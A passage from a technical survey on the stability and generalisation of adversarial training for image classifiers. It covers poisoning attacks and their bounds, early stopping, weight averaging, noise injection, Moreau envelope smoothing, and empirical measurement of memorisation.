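This is about 41 for 500 replacements. The sharper treatment of kinks lowers it to 10.2, which is still too large to rule out a complete failure. Nearly all of the 10.2 comes from the replaced examples.

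Many poisoning attacks alter every image slightly instead of replacing a few. A bound based on the number of replaced images is not useful for these attacks, but the size of the alteration gives another bound. If the poison moves each image by at most ε′, the worst-case inputs for its clean and poisoned versions are at most 2ε + ε′ apart. When the ordinary loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, each step therefore adds at most αL_z(2ε + ε′) to the distance between the clean and poisoned runs. At ε = 4/255 and ε′ = 8/255, the bound for the whole run is 31.4.

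Multiple replacements also matter for bounds that involve no attacker. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, report that formulas based on analytic constants give useless bounds even for small networks. They instead compute, for one observed training set, a region that provably contains every parameter vector that training could return after a replacement. The algorithm may be less stable on other datasets from the same source, so sensitivity at one dataset doesn't bound the expected generalization gap. They therefore also bound the sensitivity at datasets that differ from the observed one in k examples, and discount it by a factor such as e^(−k/√n). For n = 50,000 training examples, the discount becomes substantial at around 224 changed examples. With 99% confidence, the expected gap is then at most about five times the largest discounted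 value. The resulting guarantees are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other rigorous methods, on problems up to training a classification layer on top of a large language model.

Poisoned data can also make a model more sensitive to the clean examples. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study ordinary training on K machines with N examples each, f of which hold poisoned data. At each step, a central server discards f gradients and averages the K − f that agree most closely. For smooth convex losses, replacing one clean example changes the loss by at most

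2αL²T · ( f/(K − f) + 1/((K − f)N) )

and they construct a case that reaches this order. Suppose three machines send gradients of 0, −1 and just under 1. The server averages the closest pair, 0 and the positive one. Changing one example on the first machine can make its gradient slightly negative, so the server pairs it with −1 instead, and the model moves the other way. As with the kinks in the adversarial loss, a tiny difference decides between two very different updates, and more data on each machine does not remove the effect.

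### What a "stability attack" is

In the literature on poisoning, a "stability attack" makes small changes to the training images so that adversarially trained models are fragile at test time. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term, which is unrelated to replacing one example and comparing two models. Related attacks aim to lower accuracy on clean test images. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) lists several names for poisoning a whole training set, including availability attacks, generalization attacks, delusive attacks and unlearnable examples.

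The attack of Tao and colleagues makes the training images easier to classify. They train a slightly robust network, at a radius of 2/255, and then shift each training image by up to 8/255 to lower this network's loss. The shift strengthens features that predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse.

An example with a single feature shows why adversarial training doesn't detect the poisoning. Suppose the feature averages +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, and that the poison and the test-time attack can each shift it by 0.04. Poisoning raises the average for the positive class to 0.06. The attack during training lowers it to 0.02, which still points to the right class, so the model learns to use the feature. Test images are not poisoned, so the attack lowers the average from 0.02 to −0.02, which points to the wrong class.

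Training at a radius of 0.06 would make this feature useless and so protect the model. Tao and colleagues prove that, for any data and any poison of size ε, minimising the adversarial loss at a radius of 2ε ensures robustness at ε. Every input within ε of a clean image lies within 2ε of its poisoned version, so the attack during training covers it.

Their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 support this. The table lists percentage accuracy on clean test images and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

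| Training images | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |

The poison raised clean accuracy by almost six points while lowering robust accuracy by more than eleven, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would have seen only an improvement. The larger training radius restored robustness but lowered clean accuracy by eight points.

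The poisoning attack needs control of most of the dataset to do much damage. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 50.63% with a fully clean dataset, 50.56% with 20% of the images poisoned, and 41.51% with 90% poisoned. Under the counting argument, poisoning 20% of the images amounts to 10,000 replacements, which would allow a change in loss of 200 even for ordinary training. A poison designed for partial control might do more harm, but the worst-case figure doesn't predict the effect of this one.

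### A small gap on poisoned data

Wang and colleagues show that the worst-case bound on the gap stays the same under any poisoning, provided that the training and test images come from the same poisoned distribution. This is because the constants L and L_z hold for every possible image. Wang and colleagues' own bound can change, because poisoning alters the gradient variance, the starting risk, the curvature and the test loss.

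To test this, they adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, after poisoning both the training and test images with five kinds of poison at a radius of 8/255. The effective poisons, including that of Tao and colleagues, reduced both the robust generalisation gap and robust test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they varied the radius of Tao and colleagues' poison and found that both measures fell as the radius increased.

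Wang and colleagues present these trends as support for their bound, but the support is weak. For most of the poisons, they prepared the model that generates the poison using the training and test images together, with the correct labels. The poisoned test images therefore carry the same artificial hints as the training images, and a network that relies on these hints will do about equally well on both. The data-dependent parts of the convex bound are too small to predict a visible change. The non-convex bound falls with the test loss on poisoned data, but so does the largest possible gap.

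It is also unclear from their figures whether they measured robust test accuracy on clean or poisoned images. Tao and colleagues answer the practical question, because they used clean test images and found a large loss of robustness.

A small gap is therefore not evidence of robustness. The adversarial loss on clean test images is the sum of the training loss, the gap on the poisoned distribution, and the difference between the loss on clean and on poisoned images. A successful poison can keep the first two terms low and increase only the third. The remedy, a larger training radius, can also worsen the stability bound. With L_z fixed, raising the radius from 8/255 to 14/255 increases the kink term from 31.4 to 55, yet it raised robust accuracy on the poisoned dataset by 13 points.

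### Recent attacks and the training radius

Most recent work on poisoning and adversarial training measures accuracy on clean test images. By that measure, adversarial training is usually a good defence. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes it as a strong but slow countermeasure against nearly all unlearnable examples. The paper's own poison, built using only linear classifiers, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.31% to 78.15% at a training radius of 2/255, but only from 80.59% to 79.25% at 8/255.

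*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stronger poison, MI-UE, that makes a network's internal features nearly identical for all images of a class. The table compares it with SEM, an earlier poison built to withstand adversarial training. Both poisons have a radius of 8/255, and the figures are percentage accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training radius | Clean training set | SEM | MI-UE |
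|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.45 | 14.78 | 9.95 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 19.41 | 17.39 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 29.77 | 31.79 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 86.82 | 45.55 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 85.99 | 70.56 |

SEM stops working once the training radius exceeds half the poisoning radius, a limit that Zhu and colleagues report for earlier poisons of this kind. MI-UE still halves accuracy at 6/255 and lowers it by about 15 points when the two radii are equal. These figures don't show how robust the networks are, and the results of Tao and colleagues show that clean and robust accuracy can move in opposite directions.

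*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a test accuracy of 74.5% after adversarial training on its poisoned images, 21.5% below the result for the original clean images. The clean result appears to come from ordinary training, so adversarial training itself may account for part of the drop.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that adversarial training weakens poisoning in a simpler class of models, kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. In the attack it analyses, an attacker inserts many copies of a mislabelled example. The paper represents adversarial training as a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input. This penalty makes predictions vary more slowly with the input, which reduces the influence of the copies but also limits what the model can learn from clean examples.

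## Changing the training procedure to make it more stable

Longer training lowers the training loss, but it also gives two runs on neighbouring datasets more steps to diverge from each other. A change to the procedure therefore helps only if it lowers the sum of the training loss and the generalization gap.

### When to stop

With a convex loss and a constant step size, Xiao and colleagues bound the sum of the gap and the training loss above its minimum by

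(Lη + 2L²/n) · αT + D²/(αT) + L²α

where η = 2L_zε is the size of the kinks and D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best number of steps,

T* = D / ( α √(Lη + 2L²/n) )

and the lowest value of the sum, 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α.

If L = L_z = 1, α = 0.01, n = 50,000 and D = 10, then T* is about 4,000 steps with an attack of radius ε = 8/255 and about 158,000 steps with no attack (ε = 0). With batches of 128 images, that is about 10 and 404 passes through CIFAR-10, respectively. The kinks dominate at any radius in common use, so T* is nearly proportional to 1/√ε, and quadrupling the radius roughly halves it.

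Even at the best stopping time, the sum for ε = 8/255 is 5.0, more than twice the chance-level loss of 2.3. In the sharper squared-distance argument, the kinks contribute √2·Lηα√T instead of LηαT, which allows much longer training and gives a much lower sum.

| ε | Best T, published bound | Lowest sum | Best T, sharper bound | Lowest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158,000 | 0.14 | 158,000 | 0.14 |
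| 2/255 | 8,000 | 2.5 | 118,000 | 0.22 |
| 8/255 | 4,000 | 5.0 | 69,000 | 0.42 |

In both versions, a stronger attack calls for earlier stopping, but their stopping times at 8/255 differ by a factor of 17. Nobody knows D, L or L_z for a real network either, so Xiao and colleagues suggest using a validation set to decide when to stop.

The formula also fits the timing of robust overfitting in real training badly. In the usual recipe of 200 passes, the step sizes add up to about 3,900 over the first 100 passes and only about 215 over the rest. About 95% of the growth in the published bound therefore comes before the first cut in step size, but robust overfitting begins at that cut. The smaller steps let the network fit its training images much more closely, and the bound doesn't account for this.

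The benefit of early stopping also depends on the attack. When Rice and colleagues trained networks against L2 attacks with a radius of 128/255, stopping at the best epoch lowered robust test error by 1.2 percentage points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.6, 8.2 and 6.7 under L∞ attacks. This fits the theory that L2 attacks create fewer kinks, but the L2 attacks were also weaker, with a best robust error of 28.4% on CIFAR-10 against 43.2% for L∞. On ImageNet, early stopping helped more under the L2 attack, lowering robust error by 31.8 points compared with 22.8 under L∞.

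### Cyclic step sizes

In a cyclic schedule, the step size rises linearly from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero. If the peak is 2α, the average is α, so the published bound on the gap is the same as for a constant step size of α. Xiao and colleagues point out that cyclic schedules usually need fewer steps to reach a low training loss, and they regard the method as another form of early stopping. Training for 15 passes instead of 128 at the same average step size would cut the bound in the running example from 31.4 to 3.7.

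The cyclic schedule itself may even do slight harm. In the sharper bound, the kink term grows with the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes. For the same number of steps, that sum is a third larger for the cyclic schedule than for a constant one, which makes the kink term about 15% larger. Rice and colleagues' experiments also showed no advantage for smoother schedules.

In an appendix to *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues bound the effect of a kink in one step by η instead of αη. This bound is still valid for α below 1, but at α = 0.01 it is a hundred times too large and does not show the benefit of small steps.

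### Averaging the parameters

Stochastic weight averaging uses the average of the parameters along the training run as the final model. In the analysis of Xiao and colleagues, the bound on the distance between two runs grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its average over a run is half its final value. The gap for the averaged model is at most

(Lη/2 + L²/n) · αT

which is 15.7 in the running example instead of 31.4. Stopping halfway would also halve the bound on the gap, but it would double the term D²/(αT) in the training loss. Averaging leaves the training bound unchanged. With D = 10, the best stopping time rises from 4,000 to 5,600 steps and the lowest sum falls from 5.0 to 3.6.

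Averaging improves the constant in the bound, but it doesn't remove the kinks, and the bound still grows with ε and T at the same rates. In the sharper bound, where the distance grows mainly as √T, averaging lowers the kink term by only a third, and the total falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

The guarantee for the training loss also requires convexity, which ensures that the loss of an averaged model is at most the average loss of the individual models. But the average of two good neural networks can be useless, for instance if they have learned the same features in a different order. Averaging within one run works better because successive networks are usually similar. Xiao and colleagues mention another common explanation, that the average tends to lie in a wider valley of the loss.

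### Adding noise during training

Xing and colleagues try to keep training away from the kinks in the loss. At each step, they add Gaussian noise to the parameters and the input, then compute the attack and the gradient from the noisy values. They apply this gradient to the original parameters and, if necessary, project the result back into a ball of fixed radius.

The earlier example of |θ| shows why this can help. Without noise, the models that start at 0.001 and −0.001 are 0.198 apart after one step of size 0.1. We can instead add the same random number, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to both parameters before computing the gradients. The models are then on opposite sides of the kink only if that number lies between −0.001 and 0.001, which happens about 0.8% of the time. Otherwise they receive the same gradient and stay 0.002 apart.

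For linear models, Xing and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the two runs of order

(√P + 1/√n) · α√T + (Δ + 1/n + P) · αT

Here Δ is the error of the attack, and P is the probability that the noise fails to move the model to a point where the gradient changes gradually. In the running example, with an exact attack and all constants set to 1, the bound without noise is about 2.2. Noise would reduce it to 0.02 if P were zero. But if P were 1%, the term PαT alone would be 5, so noise would make the bound worse.

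Classifying fewer points as bad makes P smaller, but the remaining region then contains sharper bends, so the theorem requires a smaller step size.

The theorem covers linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed version of the hinge loss, all with Gaussian inputs. It holds with probability tending to one over the random choice of dataset, so it no longer covers the worst dataset. Xing and colleagues therefore use a variant of hypothesis stability to convert it into a bound on the gap. They also prove a related result for two-layer networks, including ReLU networks, when training adjusts only the hidden layer.

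To test the mechanism, Xing and colleagues simulated linear regression with 1,000 examples, ten input features and ε = 2. At each step, they divided the change in the gradient by the change in the parameters. A kink makes this ratio very large, so they looked mainly at its highest values. In three runs with different amounts of noise, the 99.9th percentile was 323, 234 and 248. They report that noise lowered this percentile, which is consistent with these numbers only if 323 is from the run without noise. The mean changed much less, from 179 to 168 and 175, as expected if noise mainly helps training avoid rare kinks.

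However, the ratio reflects differences between batches as well as kinks in the loss, because successive gradients came from different batches of data. Part of the change would occur even on a smooth loss, and smaller batches did produce more extreme values. On CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues also found that suitable noise narrowed the gap for deep networks.

### Smoothing the loss with a local average

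The noise method samples one nearby point at each step. EntropySGD, an existing method that Kanai and colleagues applied to adversarial training, averages over many nearby points. It replaces the training loss R(θ) with

−log ∫ exp( −R(θ′) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖² ) dθ′

The integral gives most weight to parameter vectors θ′ that have low loss and are close to θ. A larger γ concentrates the weight in a smaller neighbourhood of θ. The gradient of the new loss is γ(θ − m), where m is the weighted average of θ′, so each gradient step moves the model toward the centre of the nearby low-loss region.

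Differentiating once more shows how this removes kinks. In any direction, the new loss has curvature γ(1 − γV), where V is the variance of θ′ in that direction. Since V can't be negative, the curvature never exceeds γ, however sharp the kinks in R. If R is convex, V is at most 1/γ, so the new loss is convex too.

Kanai and colleagues prove that EntropySGD smooths non-negative, non-smooth losses, a case that earlier theory didn't cover. In their experiments, EntropySGD also sped up adversarial training and raised robust accuracy. The main drawback is the computation needed to estimate m, which takes a series of noisy gradient steps. In adversarial training, each of these steps needs its own attack.

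### The Moreau envelope method

In their 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues smooth the loss by looking for the best nearby point instead of an average. They introduce a second parameter vector u, called the anchor here, and minimise

R(θ) + (p/2)‖θ − u‖²

over both θ and u, where R is the average adversarial loss on the training set and p is a positive constant. The penalty is zero when u = θ, so the lowest possible value and the best θ are the same as before.

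The method, which they call ME-A, alternates between the two vectors:

1. Start with parameters θ and an anchor u.
2. Keep u fixed and run N steps of ordinary adversarial training on θ, with the penalty (p/2)‖θ − u‖² added to the loss.
3. Move the anchor part of the way to the result: u ← τu + (1 − τ)θ, where τ = 1 − αp and α is the step size for the anchor, at most 1/p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 T times and use u as the final model.

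In the experiments, step 2 is one pass through the data, so the method costs about as much as ordinary adversarial training.

The Moreau envelope M(u) is the lowest value of the penalised loss for a given anchor u, and θ(u) denotes the parameters that attain it. The gradient of M is p(u − θ(u)), so step 3 is a gradient step on M. For the loss |θ|, the envelope is pu²/2 when u lies within 1/p of zero and |u| − 1/(2p) elsewhere, which replaces the kink at zero with a smooth curve. With p = 1, a step of size 0.1 moves two anchors at 0.001 and −0.001 to 0.0009 and −0.0009, reducing the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.0018. The same step on |θ| itself would increase the distance to 0.198.

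The stability proof for convex losses handles the two vectors separately. For a fixed anchor, replacing one training example changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2L/n. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, with a gradient that changes by at least p per unit of distance, so the minimum moves by at most 2L/(pn). The kinks on shared examples don't affect this bound, because the proof compares the two minima, not the paths that lead to them.

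For the anchor, M is convex and smooth, so a step of size at most 1/p can't push two anchors apart on the same data. The changed example adds at most αp · 2L/(pn) = 2αL/n to their distance. After T anchor steps, the gap is therefore at most

2L²αT/n

which is the bound of Hardt and colleagues for ordinary training. It contains no ε because neither part of the proof uses the size of the kinks. For αT = 500, it is 0.02.

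### The cost of an accurate minimum

This bound assumes that step 2 finds the exact minimum. If the result can be a distance e away from it, the bound becomes

L(2L/n + 2pe) · αT

To keep the second part as small as the first, e must be at most L/(pn). Gradient descent on a loss with kinks has an error of order 1/√N after N steps, so reaching this accuracy takes about n² steps. In the running example, the error after a single pass, as given by Xiao and colleagues' formula, adds at least 4.5 to the bound. The kinks therefore still matter, but now because they make the inner minimum hard to find.

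For convex losses, plain gradient descent with the tiny steps of Bassily and colleagues achieves the same rate with the same order of effort.

The new method offers more when the loss is only weakly convex, as the adversarial loss is if the ordinary loss is smooth. If p exceeds the loss's downward curvature l, the penalty still makes the inner problem strongly convex. With anchor steps that shrink as 1/t, Xiao and colleagues prove a bound of order

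L²T^q / ( min(l, p − l) · n )

for some q below 1. It again has no ε term, provided that step 2 is accurate enough. They describe their method as the first to be uniformly stable for losses that are both weakly convex and non-smooth.

Several familiar methods are special cases. Fixing u at zero gives weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters. Weight decay changes the solution, so p has to stay small, and a small p may not outweigh the downward curvature. The networks in the experiments used weight decay of 0.0005 and still overfitted. Setting τ = 0 moves the anchor all the way to θ each time, which gives the proximal point method, and setting p = 0 leaves only weight averaging.

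An older method applies the envelope to each example's loss separately. For a neural network, it would have to store a separate copy for every example or batch, and its guarantee requires about n^4.5 steps.

In their analysis of wide two-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues used the envelope to remove the √T term while keeping a constant step size. If the inner problem is solved exactly, their bound is

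‖W_T − W′_T‖² ≤ exp(1 + 8HC_x²αT/√m) · 16C_x²α²(T + 1)²/n²

In the earlier example with 250,000 hidden units, the distance is at most 3.6, compared with about 20 for ordinary adversarial training. In an infinitely wide network, the limit falls from 7.4 to 0.07. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that every step of the changed procedure requires solving a full adversarial training problem, which itself takes many steps, each with new attacks.

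### Results on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues first tested their method on a simple loss with kinks, the sum of the absolute differences between ten parameters and a random data point. With up to 100,000 examples, the gap fell quickly toward zero for their method but not for plain gradient descent. They then trained networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, and robust test accuracy no longer declined late in training.

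The main comparison used a WideResNet-28-10, a fairly large network, on CIFAR-10, with both the standard adversarial loss and TRADES. TRADES is the sum of the ordinary loss on the clean image and a constant times the largest difference the attacker can create between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The search for this largest difference also creates kinks. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack. The extra images have labels predicted by another classifier and make up 70% of the training mix.

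| Training | Standard adversarial loss | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 50.80 | 51.91 |
| Moreau envelope | 51.66 | 55.23 |
| Plain gradient descent, extra images | 58.41 | 59.45 |
| Moreau envelope, extra images | 59.14 | 62.76 |

The method adds less than a point with the standard loss and 3.3 points with TRADES, with or without extra images. The smaller gains exceed the reported variation of about 0.2 points. But Xiao and colleagues took the baseline results from another group's paper, and differences in setup could easily account for a fraction of a point.

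Plain weight averaging does about as well. In a test with TRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 63.17% with p = 0, which is weight averaging alone. For eleven values of p between 0.00001 and 100,000, accuracy ranged from 62.40% to 63.86% with no clear trend. Raising τ from 0 to 0.995 had a much larger effect, steadily increasing accuracy from 56.86% to 63.17%, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging.

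The results at large p are hard to reconcile with the theory. At an exact minimum, the penalty balances a gradient of length at most L, so θ(u) lies within L/p of the anchor. With p = 100,000, the anchor could move by at most L/500 over 200 rounds, which is far too little to train a network unless its gradients are enormous. Yet this setting reached 63.41% accuracy. The inner training can't have been close to the minimum that the proof assumes, so the guarantee doesn't explain the result.

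Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging performs about as well as their method, and they see the proof as their method's advantage. The two perform similarly because setting τ = (t − 1)/t makes u the simple average of the networks at the ends of the epochs. The only other difference is their method's pull toward that average, which is weak or ineffective.

### Stability or more data

In the same table, extra images add 7.5 to 7.6 points in every comparison, more than twice the largest gain from the Moreau envelope. Xiao and colleagues interpret the nearly constant gains as evidence for two separate causes. In their view, the new method removes the part of the bound that contains ε, and more data reduces the part that contains 1/n.

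The sizes of the gains don't fit this account well. The bound for plain gradient descent hardly changes with n, so it gives no reason to expect a gain of 7.6 points from extra images. Accuracy gains can also add up for many reasons unrelated to two terms in a bound.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compares training on CIFAR-10 alone with training that also uses 20 million images generated by a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 alone, two 400-epoch runs produced their best networks at epochs 86 and 88. With the generated images, the best network came at the end of training, and shorter training did worse because it underfitted the data.

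By contrast, raising n from 50,000 to 20 million in the formula for T* changes the best stopping time by less than 0.1% at ε = 8/255. This doesn't contradict the upper bound, since the true gap can be far smaller than the bound, but it does show that kinks alone don't make long training harmful. Any harm they cause must depend on how often the network trains on the same images or how closely it fits them.

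The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still relies on generated images. Stability methods are most useful when good additional data are unavailable, but the table suggests that they can also be combined with such data.

### How to judge a remedy

Training for fewer steps is an easy way to shrink the gap. In the first example, stopping after 400 steps instead of 4,000 cuts the bound on the gap from 2.5 to 0.25, but raises the bound on the remaining training loss from 2.5 to 25. A fair report therefore gives robust accuracy on both the training and test sets.

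A new method should be compared with a baseline stopped at its own best epoch. A method that finished at 54% robust accuracy would beat Rice and colleagues' final CIFAR-10 network by more than five points, but it would be less accurate than the same network stopped early. Both methods should also use the same data, the same amount of computation and the same held-out images for choosing an epoch.

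The test attack should be stronger than the training attack, because methods that smooth the loss or add noise can make gradients less useful to PGD without making the network robust. In an extreme case, the CVaR network in *PRBench* lost all its accuracy under AutoAttack.

Less overfitting doesn't prove that a method worked by smoothing the kinks. Lee and Chung, for example, attribute the benefit of their teacher networks to reduced memorisation. To support the stability explanation, an experiment would have to measure the kinks or the distance between neighbouring runs, as well as accuracy.

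One successful run doesn't show that a training procedure is stable. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) tests remedies for catastrophic overfitting, a collapse that can occur when training with one-step attacks. An L2 penalty on the parameters did not prevent the collapse late in training. Limiting the size of the weights helped in part, but training could still collapse again at any point. The paper therefore counts how many of three runs stay stable, which the best run's accuracy alone would not show.

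## Measuring sensitivity in trained networks

Stability theory bounds how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced. Researchers can also measure this change by training a network on two datasets that differ in one example and comparing the results. A measurement requires no assumptions about convexity or smoothness, but it covers only the datasets, replacements and test images used.

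### Paired training runs

In a paired run, a researcher makes the comparison from the stability proofs by training one network on S and another on S′, with the same initial weights, image order, random crops and flips, and PGD starting points. Forming S′ by replacing one image works better than deleting one, because a deletion shifts every later image to a new position in the order, so the two runs differ at almost every step.

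After training, each network needs its own attack because its adversarial loss depends on its worst-case input. The difference between the two networks' adversarial losses on the same original image is one sample of the quantity that uniform stability bounds.

*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) uses the same random value for both runs in its definition, and mentions independent values as an alternative. The average difference in loss is the same either way, but it is easier to estimate when the runs share their randomness. Suppose the loss on some image has a standard deviation of 0.5 between random seeds. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.71. If sharing the seed gives the two losses a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 0.22, and a tenth as many pairs of runs are needed for the same precision. The choice does change the measured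 parameter distance, because networks with different initial weights are far apart before training begins.

### Results for ordinary training

Hardt and colleagues ran this experiment for ordinary training to accompany their stability bounds. They removed a random example from the training set, made a copy of the remaining set with another example replaced by the removed one, and trained a network on each set with the same seed. Every 100 updates, they recorded the distance between the two networks, layer by layer. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger AlexNet on ImageNet, and a recurrent network on text with 929,000 training words. To keep the CIFAR-10 experiment simple, they used constant step sizes and no data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, and still reached a test error below 20%.

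The distance between the networks grew sublinearly with the number of training steps, even though the bound for non-convex losses allows exponential growth. On ImageNet, the networks separated considerably less when the replaced example came at the end of each epoch instead of the beginning. This agrees with the proof, in which a late first use of the example leaves less time for the distance to grow.

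Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. The gap and the parameter distance also often rose together, which Hardt and colleagues read as a sign that the two are closely related. But both grow during training, so they would rise together even if neither caused the other. A stricter test would compare training procedures at the same training loss to see whether the one with the larger distance also has the larger gap.

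No comparable experiment seems to have been published for adversarial training. Researchers have instead checked the theory against accuracy curves, such as those of Xiao and colleagues, which don't show how far apart two neighbouring runs are. A paired experiment would also need a comparison at ε = 0. The sharper bound for convex losses with kinks grows as √T, but a curve of that shape would not by itself be evidence of kinks, because Hardt and colleagues found slower-than-linear growth without any attack.

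### Why the largest measured change is not the worst case

The largest average change among a few hundred pairs can't exceed the uniform stability, and it may be much smaller. If one replacement in 10,000 has a large effect, 100 random replacements will miss all such cases 99% of the time. The starting dataset also matters, because the definition includes mislabelled and random datasets that nobody would normally train on.

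Noise can also make the estimate too high. The definition takes the maximum after averaging over the randomness of training, but an experiment has only a few seeds per replacement. If 80 replacements have no average effect and each measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.22, the largest measured difference will typically be about 0.5. An experimenter can avoid this error by picking the most influential replacements with one set of seeds and measuring them again with new ones.

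The swapping proof shows that uniform stability can't be smaller than the expected generalisation gap, so a measured gap gives a rough lower estimate without any retraining. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 ended with a 51-point gap between robust training and test accuracy. If the loss counts robust errors, the uniform stability of that procedure is therefore at least about 0.51. If a paired experiment on the same procedure found only tiny changes, it would have tested the wrong images, most likely by leaving out the replaced one.

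### Why parameter distance can mislead

If each of the roughly 11 million parameters in a ResNet-18 moves by 0.001, the total distance is 3.3. Although this looks large next to a gradient bound of L = 1, the predictions may hardly change, because many directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the output. A short move, however, can change the loss sharply where the loss is steep. Hardt and colleagues point out that slow growth of the distance is a stricter requirement than stability, so a large distance doesn't prove that the algorithm is unstable.

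Training also amplifies differences unrelated to the data. Parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the last digits of the result. Over thousands of steps, these rounding errors can grow until two runs with identical data and the same seed produce clearly different networks. An experiment therefore needs a control pair in which no image changes. If the control networks end up as far apart as those trained with a replaced image, the distance measures training's sensitivity to any disturbance, not the influence of that image.

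One can track a model's predictions instead of its parameters. For two runs that start from the same weights but differ in one replaced training example, *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the difference in test predictions by the sum of two terms. The first is the effect of the replaced example's gradient at the start of training. The second is the change in the "transfer operator", which describes how the initial gradients on the training examples turn into changes in the test predictions over the whole run. Multiplying the sum by the most that the loss can change per unit change in prediction gives a stability bound for that pair of runs.

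The paper describes these quantities as computable for a specific run. But the second part compares the operators of both datasets, so calculating it exactly requires information from both runs, and the result applies only to that pair of datasets, not the worst-case pair. Adversarial training makes this harder because the perturbed training images depend on the network and can change abruptly as it changes, which the operator would have to account for.

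### Memorisation scores

A memorisation score measures how much a network's answer on a training image depends on having trained on that image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use the definition

mem(i) = P[correct on zᵢ, trained on S] − P[correct on zᵢ, trained on S without zᵢ]

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score of 1 means that the network always gets the image right after training on it and never otherwise, as with the one-of-a-kind images in the earlier example.

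Estimating the scores directly takes a great deal of compute. For a standard deviation of 0.1, each image needs about 100 networks trained without it, or five million networks for a dataset of 50,000 images. At the 30 seconds per epoch that *PRBench* reports for PGD training of a ResNet-18, a run of 200 epochs takes 100 minutes, and five million runs would take about 950 years on one machine.

Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation needed by training every network on a random 70% of the images. The same networks can then be used to score every image, because about 70% of them trained on any given image and 30% didn't. The estimated score is the difference in accuracy on that image between the two groups. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. By their lemma, the standard deviation of each estimate is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks and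 0.049 with 2,000. However, the scores describe training on a smaller dataset, where a single image usually matters more.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Many of these images were unusual but valid examples that help with similar test images, and others were outliers or had wrong labels. A training procedure that ignored all the memorised images would be more stable, but it would make more mistakes on rare kinds of images.

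Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 depended strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

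Repeating this measurement under adversarial training would show whether removing an image affects only similar images or many unrelated ones. That would help to decide whether robust overfitting comes mainly from memorisation or from kinks. The search would have to include small changes and pairs of images from different classes, which Feldman and Zhang's thresholds exclude.

The measurement would take about nine months on one machine, since it needs 4,000 adversarial training runs of 100 minutes each. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut for ordinary networks, retraining only the last layer on features from a single network. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, apparently because most memorisation happens in the earlier layers.

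Measuring the average score requires no retraining because, by the swapping argument, the average of mem(i) over the training set is, in expectation, almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy. An ordinary network with 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.05. If we count an image as correct only when the network withstands the attack, the standard adversarially trained networks of Cheng and colleagues have an average of about 0.51. Adversarial training makes correct answers depend far more on having seen the particular image. The average doesn't show whether half the images have a score near 1 or all of them have a score near 0.5.

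### Memorising random labels

A worst-case analysis must include bad datasets, and random labelling is one way to create one for testing. If every CIFAR-10 image has a label chosen at random from the ten classes, the other images contain no information about that label, so a network that has not trained on the image predicts its label correctly only 10% of the time. Any training accuracy above 10% must come from memorisation.

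Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 with true labels and with random labels, using ten attack steps and ε = 8/255. With true labels, both plain PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on clean and attacked training images. With random labels, TRADES still reached nearly 100% on both, but PGD training failed to converge, even when they changed the network, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the radius.

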